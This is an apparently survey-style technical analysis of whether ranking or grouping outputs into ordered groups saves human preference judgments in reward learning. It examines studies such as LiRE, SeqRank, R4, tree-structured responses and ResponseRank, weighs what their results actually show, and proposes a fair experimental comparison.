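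Long rankings could have the opposite effect. Plackett-Luce assumes that people distinguish two outputs equally well whether they see only those two or seven others as well. Suppose ranking nine outputs makes people less careful and shrinks every score difference by the same factor. For nearly equal outputs, the information falls with the square of that factor, so the 2.7-fold advantage per output read would disappear if differences shrank to about 60% of their original size. An annotator who would pick the better of two outputs 73% of the time in a separate comparison would then order them correctly about 65% of the time in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only small sets, and cite advice to compare no more than seven options.

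If the preference model is wrong, the theory can even predict savings that don't exist. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that ranking $K$ items at a time can cut the number of queries by a factor of order $K$, up to a limit. The proof relies on the Plackett-Luce model, under which comparisons between separate pairs within one ranking are independent. A program could therefore show an annotator five copies of A and five of B and count the result as five independent votes. A person would probably notice the copies and give the same answer each time. The paper warns that the saving may be an artefact of the model.

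Near-copies cause a related problem. Suppose annotators choose A over B half the time, and are then also offered a third output almost identical to A. Plackett-Luce predicts that each of the three will win a third of the time. But people who prefer B will probably still choose it, so B wins half the time and the two versions of A split the rest. A reward model fitted to these choices would score B about 0.69 above A, although annotators choose A and B equally often when shown only those two. Responses sampled from the same language model can be this similar.

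Tang and Feng's training framework in *Beyond Pairwise* also supports models based on rank positions instead of underlying scores. Such a model may describe people's choices better, but the savings proved for Plackett-Luce don't automatically apply to it. Saha and Gopalan's algorithms, for example, depend on the assumption that adding a third output never changes the relative chances of the first two being chosen.

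## Do ordered groups save judgments in control tasks?

In simulated robot tasks with an error-free annotator, ordered groups can save more than half of the judgments. LiRE had a higher average success rate with 200 judgments than a flat reward model with the same score function had with 500. There is much less evidence from real people, and in several newer studies the gain may come from something other than grouping.

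### LiRE on simulated robot arms

Choi and colleagues ran their main tests on eight tasks from Meta-World, a simulator in which a robot arm presses buttons, closes boxes and opens drawers. The reward model and the policy both learned from a fixed set of recordings, so the policy couldn't try anything new during training. The recordings came from agents in training, which succeeded about half the time by the end of their own training.

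They made new recordings because, on a popular benchmark, policies can do well even with the wrong reward. Offline training avoids behaviour that the recordings don't cover, which can be enough to succeed when the recordings are good. To rule this out, they also trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere. On the button-press-topdown task, policies succeeded 88.3% of the time with the true reward and 12.1% with the zero reward.

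The judgments came from the simulated annotator described earlier, which compares the true rewards of two segments and never makes a mistake. All methods received the same number of judgments, but not the same number of distinct segments. With 500 judgments, the flat model used 1,000 segments and LiRE used about 237.

LiRE changes both the data and the formula that turns scores into preference probabilities (the score function). The table separates the two changes. It shows success rates with 500 judgments, averaged over six random seeds:

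| Task | Flat, usual score | Groups, usual score | Flat, new score | Groups, new score (LiRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 9.6% | 12.9% | 36.9% | 67.2% |
| box-close | 10.3% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 51.5% |
| dial-turn | 50.2% | 65.9% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| sweep | 79.8% | 82.7% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 0.1% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 79.1% |
| sweep-into | 24.8% | 24.9% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
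| drawer-open | 98.1% | 98.7% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| lever-pull | 50.5% | 57.9% | 70.2% | 95.7% |
| **Average** | 40.4% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 74.8% |

On button-press-topdown, the flat baseline did no better than the zero reward. The new score function raised success to 36.9%, and adding groups raised it to 67.2%. Across all eight tasks, groups added 5 points with the usual score function and 21 points with the new one, so the two changes work much better together than separately.

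Nearly all of that 21-point gain comes from four tasks. On the other four, groups changed the result by less than 2.5 points, well within the variation between runs. The largest gain was on button-press-topdown-wall, where LiRE succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a policy trained on the true reward. Success on that task is therefore a poor measure of how accurately the reward model has learned the true reward.

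Choi and colleagues also compared LiRE with 200 judgments to the flat baseline with 1,000. LiRE averaged 66.1% and the baseline 43.8%, but the baseline used the usual score function. A fairer comparison is with the flat model that used the new score function and 500 judgments, which averaged 53.7%. LiRE did better than this model on five of the eight tasks, with 60% fewer judgments.

### Could longer training or better questions do the same?

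Both reward models were trained for 300 passes over their data, but LiRE's data contained about 11 pairs per judgment, so its model trained on about 11 times as many pairs in each pass. When Choi and colleagues increased the passes to 5,000, the flat baseline's average rose from 40.4% to 56.7% with no extra judgments.

By then the flat model had processed about 2.5 million pairs, counting repeats. LiRE had processed about 1.7 million in its original 300 passes and averaged only 45.9% with the usual score function. Some of LiRE's original advantage may therefore have come from more training.

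Longer training didn't close the gap, because LiRE improved too. After 5,000 passes, LiRE averaged 74.6% with the usual score function and 81.0% with the new one. At that point groups added about 18 points and the new score function only 6, which is good evidence that the groups matter. But LiRE had again trained on far more pairs, and the experiments don't show how well the flat model would do if trained until it stopped improving.

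Choosing isolated pairs more carefully also helps. One flat method, OPRL, trains several reward models and collects judgments on the pairs where they disagree most. On four tasks where every method used the new score function, random pairs averaged 48.9%, OPRL 58.8% and LiRE 73.4%. Better pair selection achieved about two fifths of LiRE's gain over random pairs without using groups.

### When groups don't help

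The clearest counterexample is the Sweep task, where LiRE succeeded 75.9% of the time with 1,000 judgments, compared with 90.8% for the flat baseline. LiRE also did slightly worse with 1,000 judgments than with 500.

The ranked lists don't seem to be the problem. When Choi and colleagues trained on them with the listwise loss, which gives every group a target score, success on sweep rose to 99.1%. But across the eight tasks, the listwise loss averaged 70.1%, compared with 82.9% for the pairwise loss, and on button-press-topdown-wall it reached only 23.9%, compared with 81.5%. A team without a true reward to test against would struggle to choose between the two losses.

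LiRE also did better than a flat model on simulated walking and hopping. Both methods used 500 judgments and the new score function. LiRE's total reward per attempt was 822 on walker-walk and 99 on hopper-hop, compared with 677 and 54 for the flat model. Training with the true reward gave 840 and 158. On a second set of Meta-World recordings, which included expert behaviour, LiRE beat the flat model on all three tasks, but on one of them a method that trains the policy directly on isolated pairs reached 41.0%, compared with LiRE's 25.3%.

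### List length, wrong answers and ties

If the groups are responsible for the gain, longer lists should help even when the score function and the total number of judgments stay the same. Choi and colleagues tested this on two tasks by changing the maximum number of judgments per list, with 500 judgments in total:

| Judgments per list | button-press-topdown | lever-pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 36.9% | 70.2% |
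| 2 | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 (default) | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 (one list) | 77.7% | 99.3% |

The trend is uneven but clearly upward. A single list covers the fewest segments, yet it did best on both tasks. In these tests, more information about how the segments compare helped more than a wider variety of segments.

LiRE handled wrong answers better than the earlier worked example might suggest. The script gave random wrong answers at rates of up to 30%, regardless of how different the two segments were. Placing a segment took about two judgments on average, so at the highest rate only about half of the segments would have been placed without a wrong answer. LiRE's success still fell less than the flat model's, and on lever-pull LiRE with 30% errors beat the flat model with none. This is likely partly because the limit of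 100 judgments per list confines each mistake to one list out of five. Random errors are also easier to average out than a bias that affects every answer in the same direction.

LiRE is more sensitive to ties. A segment's total reward ranges from 0 to 250, so the usual tie threshold of 12.5 means that the annotator can notice a difference of 5% of the range. With a threshold of 25, or 10% of the range, LiRE lost its advantage on button-press-topdown and only matched the flat model with the same score function. People who can't reliably see differences of 10% might get little from LiRE on a task like this.

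### What SeqRank's gains measure

Hwang and colleagues tested SeqRank during policy training, so the annotator judged new behaviour as the policy improved. The annotator was again an error-free script, this time without an "equal" option. All methods received the same number of judgments within each task, ranging from 200 to 40,000 across tasks. The results are averages over ten seeds.

Root comparison, which compares each new segment with the best so far, raised total reward across five locomotion tasks by 29.0%. Quadruped-walk, where reward rose from 354 to 729, accounted for 63% of that increase. Reward rose by only 5% on walker-walk and 7% on cheetah-run. On six manipulation tasks, average success rose from 65.7% to 82.1%, a relative increase of 25.0%.

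Sequential comparison, which compares each segment with the one before it, gained 10.3% in locomotion but only 1.2% in manipulation. On three of the six manipulation tasks, it did slightly or clearly worse than isolated pairs, even though it produces about 1.4 labelled pairs per judgment.

Root comparison may work better partly because every question involves the best segment so far, which concentrates the judgments on good behaviour. Training only on the pairs the annotator judged would separate this effect from the benefit of derived pairs, but the main experiments don't include that test.

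Choi and colleagues compared LiRE with sequential comparison on their own eight tasks, using the new score function for both. With 500 judgments, LiRE averaged 74.8% and sequential comparison 61.8%. They left out root comparison, SeqRank's stronger rule, so it isn't clear how much LiRE's extra sorting helps.

### Trials with people and a real robot

LiRE's only human annotator was one of its authors, who gave 200 judgments for each of three methods on a new set of button-press-topdown recordings. With the usual score function, the success rate was 38.0% for isolated pairs, 40.9% for SeqRank and 78.3% for LiRE. With the new function, the rates were 43.3%, 74.1% and 90.7%. All three methods used the same score function and number of judgments in each comparison, so LiRE's advantage over isolated pairs can reasonably be credited to its lists. But results from a single annotator who knows the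 method can't show how it would work for other people.

Hwang and colleagues recruited 35 participants to train a simulated cheetah to run. Five trained models from scratch with 200 judgments. Root comparison increased the reward by 47.7% over isolated pairs, and sequential comparison increased it by 38.6%. The other 30 gave 20 judgments each to adjust models already trained on simulated feedback, and SeqRank outperformed isolated pairs there too. These results are more convincing than a test by one author, though the larger gains come from only five people.

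They also trained a real robot arm to place a block on a target. The policy first practised in a simulator and then trained for 3,000 steps on the real arm, with 800 judgments per method and a reward model that started from scratch:

| Method | Successful placements | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated pairs | 34.4% | 75.8% |
| Sequential comparison | 41.0% | 80.9% |
| Root comparison | 50.5% | 84.9% |

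The accuracy figures show that the reward model itself improved, which a higher success rate alone doesn't prove. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether a person or a script judged the robot's behaviour.

### Comparing several behaviours at once

The idea of getting more from each question predates both methods. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, showed people two new robot movements together with their previous favourite and asked them to rank all three, because picking only the best wouldn't show how the other two compare. By the previous section's formulas for equally good options, ranking three is worth about 2.3 judged pairs, while picking the best of five is worth 1.6. Their study with 15 participants compared the whole system with learning from demonstrations alone, so it doesn't isolate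 the benefit of ranking.

Kompatscher and colleagues tested their on-screen groups with ten people who had at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning. After a 30-minute introduction, each participant trained a simulated one-legged hopper with two tools, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with each. One tool showed isolated pairs of behaviours, while the other showed a map of all the behaviours, from which the user could choose two groups to compare.

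The group tool produced 86.7% more labelled pairs in the same time, with a lower error rate (10.8% compared with 12.8%). The resulting policies earned 60.9% more reward on average, but with only ten participants this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the group tool as more efficient but harder to use.

The number of labelled pairs depends on how the program counts them. Comparing two groups of eight could yield 64 pairs, but Kompatscher and colleagues kept only eight, just enough to include every behaviour. When they used all possible pairs, training often settled on a mediocre policy, so derived pairs are not necessarily useful extra data.

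Their simulations on six tasks help separate the effect of grouping from the effect of choosing what to compare. A simulated user that freely chose the groups achieved 69.3% higher normalised rewards than one that judged isolated pairs. When the researchers gave each method the same number of labelled pairs, groups suggested by the program did significantly worse than isolated pairs. Freely chosen groups still did better than isolated pairs, but not significantly. The simulated user also had an unrealistic advantage, because it chose groups by their true rewards. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from picking informative comparisons, and the rest from collecting more labelled pairs.

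### Groups without pairwise judgments

If an annotator rates 100 segments and puts 20 in each of five classes, the order of the classes gives 4,000 ranked pairs from 100 answers. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use such ratings in a method called R4:

1. The program draws one segment from each rating class.
2. The reward model scores the segments, and the program ranks them by score. It uses an approximate ranking that changes smoothly with the scores, so that training can adjust them.
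3. The loss is the average squared difference between each segment's rank and its rating.

Suppose three segments have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3$, or about 0.67, and it would be zero if the ranks matched the ratings. Unlike LiRE's tie labels, this loss doesn't push segments in the same class towards equal scores. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, a reward model minimises the loss exactly when it satisfies the group-level constraint on the rated data.

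R4 learned significantly faster than another rating method and three pairwise methods on three of six simulated locomotion tasks. It reached significantly higher final rewards than these methods on four of the six. Each method was run with five seeds, and a script supplied all the labels from the true reward. The budget counted one rated segment as equal to one compared pair, so a pairwise annotator would have to watch twice as many segments for the same budget.

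That advantage can't be credited to grouping alone. R4 also asked for more feedback early in training and chose segments differently. When the researchers removed both features on three tasks, R4 did about as well on two of them. The script also applied exact, consistent boundaries between classes, which people can't do. In a study with eight people, participants used 4 to 12 classes and often gave different ratings to segments with similar true rewards. R4 still beat the other rating method with 100 human ratings per task, but both methods used ordered groups, and the study didn't include pairwise judgments.

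In the August 2026 study *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked images of a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained one reward model on whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss and another on the same rankings split into pairs. Both used the same number of calls to GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss, not of grouping.

The best Plackett-Luce setting averaged 86% success. One of the two ranking methods came first among the preference-based methods on two of the three tasks, and a method that asked about one pair at a time did best on the third. The study claims that rankings match or beat the alternatives on every task, but this depends on picking the best of three ranking sizes for each task, which gives rankings more chances to win. Even a clear win would show only that rankings save calls to a model, not that they save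 human judgments.

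## Do ordered groups save judgments for language models?

Ordered groups are harder to use with language models than with simulated robots, because most prompts have only a few responses to sort. The most relevant studies change related steps, such as how a program generates the responses, how it ranks the comparisons, how finely annotators grade, or which pairs annotators see, and none of them sorts responses into groups. Two report a better reward model from the same number of pairs, but neither shows that ordered groups reduce the number of human judgments needed.

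### Responses that share a beginning

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, arrange the responses to each prompt in a tree. The prompt is the root, each node below it holds a piece of text, and a path from the root to a leaf spells out a complete response. The data come from three steps:

1. The language model starts a response. When the current piece of text is long enough and reaches the end of a clause or sentence, the program branches and samples two continuations.
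2. The program repeats this on each branch, down to a depth of three, which gives at most eight responses per prompt.
3. It draws random pairs of complete responses, and a judge says which is better.

The program samples more freely near the root, so that the branches differ early, and more cautiously near the leaves. In one example, two answers to a request for a strawberry smoothie recipe share a list of ingredients and differ only in the instructions that follow, so the judgment compares only the instructions. In a full tree of eight responses, two different responses drawn at random have a 3/7 chance of sharing some text.

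This hierarchy organizes text, and no branch ranks above another in quality. The program derives no extra pairs, so the feedback efficiency is 1, the same as for isolated pairs. Any improvement has to come from the responses and how they relate to each other.

Qiu and colleagues compared the tree with the usual approach of sampling each response independently. They used about 20,000 pairs per method on each of three tasks, and GPT-4 supplied all the labels in place of human annotators. They then trained 7-billion-parameter policies with each reward model, and GPT-4 judged the policies' responses to new prompts:

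| Task | Tree beats independent | Tree beats starting model | Independent beats starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 74% | 78% | 72% |
| School mathematics | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| Dialogue summaries | 58% | 66% | 58% |
| **Average** | 65% | 70% | 62% |

On the mathematics task, the final policies can also be compared by the share of test problems they solved, without relying on GPT-4's judgments. The starting model solved 36%, the policy trained on independent responses solved 43%, and the policy trained on trees solved 51%. The independent responses in the training data were slightly more accurate than those in the trees, so the gain from trees probably comes from a better reward model.

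It is less clear that the shared text caused the improvement. The tree's sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, started at 1.4 near the root and decreased from there, while the baseline used 1.2 throughout. The tree's conversational responses were also about 15% shorter, even counting the shared beginnings. Independent responses with the same mix of temperatures and lengths would be a better baseline.

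The tree might save reading time. If annotators skip the text that two responses share, they have 21% less to read per tree pair on average. The saving is about 25% for conversation and mathematics and almost nothing for summaries. But Qiu and colleagues didn't time any human annotators, and responses that differ only in their endings may take longer to tell apart.

They also trained tree-based reward models on 21,000, 42,000 and 85,000 comparisons and found that more data helped. Without a matching curve for independent responses, this result doesn't show how many comparisons the tree saves.

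### The claimed reduction in uncertainty

The paper's main theoretical result is that, with $n$ judged pairs, a tree can reduce reward uncertainty by a factor of up to order $\log n/\log\log n$. The proof treats responses as points in a network. Two points are linked if the judge compared them, or if they are already similar according to the pretrained model. To estimate how much better one response is than another, one follows a path of links between them and adds up the variances of the links. If a similarity link has a variance of 2 and a judged pair has a variance of 1, a path with two similarity links and one judged pair has a variance of 5. The theorem bounds this variance, averaged over all pairs of responses.

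The answer depends on how diverse the task is. Suppose one divides all possible responses into $M$ clusters of similar size, and the uncertainty within a cluster shrinks in proportion to $M^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out a constant that both share, the bounds are

$$\text{independent: } \frac{(\log n)^{1+\alpha}}{n^{\alpha}\log\log n} \qquad\qquad \text{tree: } \frac{(\log n)^{2\alpha}}{n^{\alpha}}$$

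Dividing the first by the second gives the tree's advantage, $(\log n)^{1-\alpha}/\log\log n$. The headline figure is the limit of this ratio as $\alpha$ approaches zero. For 20,000 pairs, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants, it works out as follows:

| $\alpha$ | Independent bound divided by tree bound | Reduction in $n^{-\alpha}$ from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4.3 | almost none |
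| 0.1 | 3.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 43% |

The advantage is therefore largest when extra data barely helps, and at $\alpha = 0.8$ the tree has the worse bound for a dataset of this size.

The result also requires the similarity links to stay uncertain, which Qiu and colleagues associate with limited data. If that uncertainty shrinks to zero, independent responses do better by a factor of $(\log n)^{2\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$, or about 2.5 for 20,000 pairs and $\alpha = 0.5$. For less diverse tasks, the two methods have the same rate.

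Both formulas are upper bounds, so a lower bound doesn't prove that the actual uncertainty is lower. The theory also describes a single prompt whose tree grows with the dataset, and numerical judgments of the size of each preference. The experiments used many prompts with at most eight responses each, and GPT-4 only named the better response or declared a tie. The theorem is a reasonable motivation for trying trees, but it doesn't explain the 65% win rate.

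### Ranking comparisons instead of responses

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, put the comparisons in order rather than the responses. Their method needs a sign of how strong each preference is, such as how quickly the annotator answered:

1. The program divides the comparisons into sets within which the signal means roughly the same thing. For response times, each set might contain one annotator's answers, because some people read faster than others.
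2. It sorts each set from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. The reward model predicts a score gap for each comparison, the winner's score minus the loser's. Training fits these gaps to the sorted order with the Plackett-Luce loss. An extra item with a fixed gap of zero goes at the bottom, which pushes all the real gaps above zero.

Suppose a set has two comparisons, and the reward model picks the right winner in both, with predicted gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. The flat loss is 0.64 whichever preference is stronger. ResponseRank's loss is 0.87 if the larger gap belongs to the stronger preference and 1.76 if it belongs to the weaker one. For a set with only one comparison, ResponseRank's loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so a dataset can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

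The method compares score gaps, so the free constant for each prompt cancels out. This is an advantage for language models because a single ranking can include comparisons from many prompts, which avoids the short lists that limit LiRE. The ranking still can't be used to tell whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another.

In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the flat model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times made ResponseRank clearly worse, which suggests that the response times were useful.

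The more relevant test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations for each comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues tried several strength signals and ran each version with 30 random seeds. Agreement among the four annotators worked best, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 3.0 percentage points over the flat model. With this signal, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the flat model's final score. Asking annotators whether a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to rate categories and write justifications.

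The 30% saving is in the number of pairs, and measuring agreement takes four judgments per pair. Labelling 700 pairs this way takes 2,800 judgments, which saves 1,200 for a team that would otherwise have judged 1,000 pairs four times each. A team that normally asks one person per pair could use the same 2,800 judgments on 2,800 different pairs, and the 30% figure doesn't show which use is better.

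Some of the improvement on MultiPref's own test set comes from the loss rather than the strength signal, since a version with random strengths also beat the flat model there after three passes over the data. Random strengths brought no such gain on RewardBench 2, so the 3.0-point improvement there is better evidence that agreement carries useful information.

### Finer answers and ties

More detailed answers from annotators could also provide more information per comparison. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators to grade each preference on four levels, then trained on the top two without distinguishing them and discarded the rest. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that this wastes judgments already paid for.

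They treat each answer as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75 and "same" 0.5, and these numbers go into the soft-label loss described earlier. The main assumption is that annotators' labels are correct on average.

Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. With two options, a random annotator answers "better" 80% of the time, and the label has a variance of 0.16. With three options, annotators could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. If "better" counts as 1 and "same" as 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06, so each judgment is less noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that this benefit holds more generally. They also suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response.

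In their experiments, reward models became more accurate as the labels became finer, from two levels to three, to five, and finally to the exact preference probability. This held both for data like the training set and for unfamiliar data. In another experiment, including some tied pairs improved the reward model even with the same total number of training pairs. Ties therefore seem worth keeping, which is encouraging for methods that build groups from them.

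But an annotator can't report an exact probability, and the assumption about averages can easily fail. If 60% of people would prefer A, but every annotator answers "same" because the responses are close, the average label is 0.5, and asking more people won't correct it. LiRE's simulated annotator also answers "same" when differences are small.

### Which pairs should annotators see?

A program can also save judgments by choosing better pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compare several ways of doing this in a simulation. Each of 100 items has a hidden value, a script gives noisy answers that include ties, and the measure of success is the correlation between the estimated and true values. Three of the methods matter most here:

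- **Bradley-Terry with random pairs**, the usual baseline.
- **Borda-Copeland**, which compares every item with every other and scores each by its wins. One round takes 4,950 comparisons.
- **Swiss InfoGain**, which is based on the Swiss system in chess tournaments. After a random first round, it pairs items whose contest is hardest to predict. It scores each possible pair by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated chance that the first item wins. An even contest scores 0.25 and a 90–10 contest scores 0.09.

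Borda-Copeland reached a correlation of about 0.96 with 4,950 comparisons, and Swiss InfoGain did slightly better with a budget of around 550. The smaller set of noisy answers is unlikely to contain more information, so part of that result may come from how each method turns answers into scores. In a second test with larger budgets, Swiss InfoGain stopped after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and the baseline needed more than 17,500 to beat it. Borda-Copeland was best with very large budgets.

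The Swiss method sorts items into score bands, which resemble ordered groups that the program revises after every round. An early mistake therefore doesn't permanently set an item's place, as it can in LiRE. Annotators can also judge all the pairs in a round at the same time. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also tried quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, but left it out of the main comparison because it did much worse. This result suggests that sorting can work poorly with noisy answers, but it isn't a direct test of LiRE because they scored items by their wins instead of their final positions.

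The simulation involves no language model. All 100 items can be compared with one another, and no reward model has to score new ones. The savings may be much smaller when each prompt has only nine responses.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) also favour close comparisons in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on Bradley-Terry models. In their theory, the bound on the error in a score gap grows with $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that one output is preferred to the other. This is 4 for an even pair, 11 for a 90–10 pair and 101 for a 99–1 pair. By that standard, the comparisons late in each LiRE search are good ones because they involve near neighbours, but many of the pairs LiRE derives are between distant groups, where the bound is weakest.

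They call their goal order consistency, which means that the reward model puts any two responses in the correct order, even if they answer different prompts. One way to pursue it is to train a classifier to predict, from a single response, whether that response won or lost its comparison. If the classifier is right about both responses in a pair, it also puts them in the right order. This in effect sorts the dataset into two ordered groups, winners and losers. The groups are crude, because a mediocre response that beat a terrible one counts as a winner.

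Sun and colleagues also find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts help fix each prompt's free constant. They would also allow much longer lists, since one response to each of 100 prompts could form a single LiRE list. But the theory assumes that people can compare responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same prompt.

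Their experiments covered six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, three types of reward model, four levels of annotation availability and five random seeds. All combinations together make 12,960 runs. The results support the classifier as an alternative to Bradley-Terry. The design also varies how the program forms pairs, including across prompts. The range of settings is unusually wide, but fixed noise levels can't capture how much harder people might find it to compare responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a proof.

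### How to test a group-level constraint

Reward model benchmarks often report accuracy on pairs, which can hide violations of the group order. The six responses from the first section show why. The reward model scored A at 2.1, B at 1.2, C at 0.9, D at 0.4, E at 1.0 and F at −0.3, and the correct order is A above {B, C} above {D, E, F}. Several measures give different pictures of the same scores:

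| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on all pairs from different groups | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Accuracy on pairs from neighbouring groups | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Accuracy at the lower boundary only | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Whole order satisfied? | No, because E outscores C |
| Spread of scores in the bottom group | 1.3 |
| Distance between the averages of the middle and bottom groups | 0.68 |

Accuracy at the boundaries between neighbouring groups matters more as the number of groups grows. With five groups of four responses, 160 pairs contain responses from different groups, and only 64 of those pairs come from neighbouring groups. A reward model that ordered every distant pair correctly and ordered neighbouring pairs at random would still score 80% overall.

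The spread of scores within a group shows whether the model gives its members similar scores. Dividing it by the distance between groups is necessary because doubling every score would double the spread without changing any ranking. Here the spread among D, E and F, the bottom group, is almost twice that group's distance from the middle group.

RewardBench 2 includes a subset for ties that tests something similar. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gaps among the right answers. These conditions apply to only two groups of answers, so they don't test whether a model can keep several levels of quality apart.

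None of these measures shows whether the predicted score gaps are the right size. To check this, Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson Distance Correlation, which correlates the true and predicted gaps across many pairs of outputs, ignoring which output scores higher. The exact version requires true scores, so it is mainly useful in simulations.

The test labels also need to come from direct judgments, preferably several per pair. If the same sorting procedure builds both the training and test groups, its systematic errors will appear in both, and a model that learned them will look accurate.

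### What would a fair trial look like?

A fair trial would compare groups with isolated pairs at equal annotator time, using the same pool of prompts and the same loss. Suppose the pool has 5,000 prompts with nine responses each. The researchers set aside 1,000 prompts for testing, so that no test prompt appears in training, and pay for 10, 20, 40 and 80 hours of annotation per method. They then train four kinds of reward model:

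- One on sorted groups, with derived pairs included.
- One on only the pairs that annotators judged while building those groups. This costs no extra annotation and shows whether the derived pairs help.
- One on isolated pairs from the same prompts as the groups.
- One on isolated pairs from as many prompts as the time allows.

The last two are both necessary because the main advantage of isolated pairs is that they can be spread across more prompts. Sorting nine responses takes up to 21 judgments, so 2,100 judgments might cover only 100 prompts, while isolated pairs could cover 2,100. Training the flat model only on the same 100 prompts would remove this advantage. Comparing only with the widely spread pairs would mix the effect of grouping with the effect of seeing more prompts.

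All four models should use the Bradley-Terry loss with ties labelled 0.5, and each should train until its accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving. Otherwise the model with more labelled pairs also gets more training. Testing several budgets allows the result to be expressed as a saving. If groups reach a given accuracy after 30 hours of annotation and isolated pairs take 40, groups save 25% of the time.

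The two studies that come closest meet only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Tree-structured data (Qiu and colleagues) | ResponseRank on MultiPref (Kaufmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments from people | No, GPT-4 | Yes |
| Equal annotator time | Equal number of pairs instead | Equal number of pairs instead |
| Same prompts for both methods | Yes | Yes |
| Test on new prompts | Yes | Yes, with RewardBench 2 |
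| Same loss | Yes | No, the loss is what changes |
| Several budgets | For the tree only | Yes |
| Ordered groups of responses | No | No |

The other three are further from meeting the conditions, and none of the five meets them all. Liu and colleagues keep the form of the loss and the number of training pairs fixed when they add ties, but they compare types of label rather than grouped and isolated responses. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos test many budgets, but without any prompts or people. Sun and colleagues vary the amount of annotation and its noise, but don't measure annotator time.

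A cheaper first step would be to reuse a dataset in which people had judged every pair among several responses to each prompt. A program could run LiRE on this dataset, answering its questions from the stored judgments and hiding the rest, then compare the resulting model with a flat model trained on the same number of randomly chosen judgments. This would test whether groups save real human judgments, but it couldn't show how much longer people take when the questions get harder.
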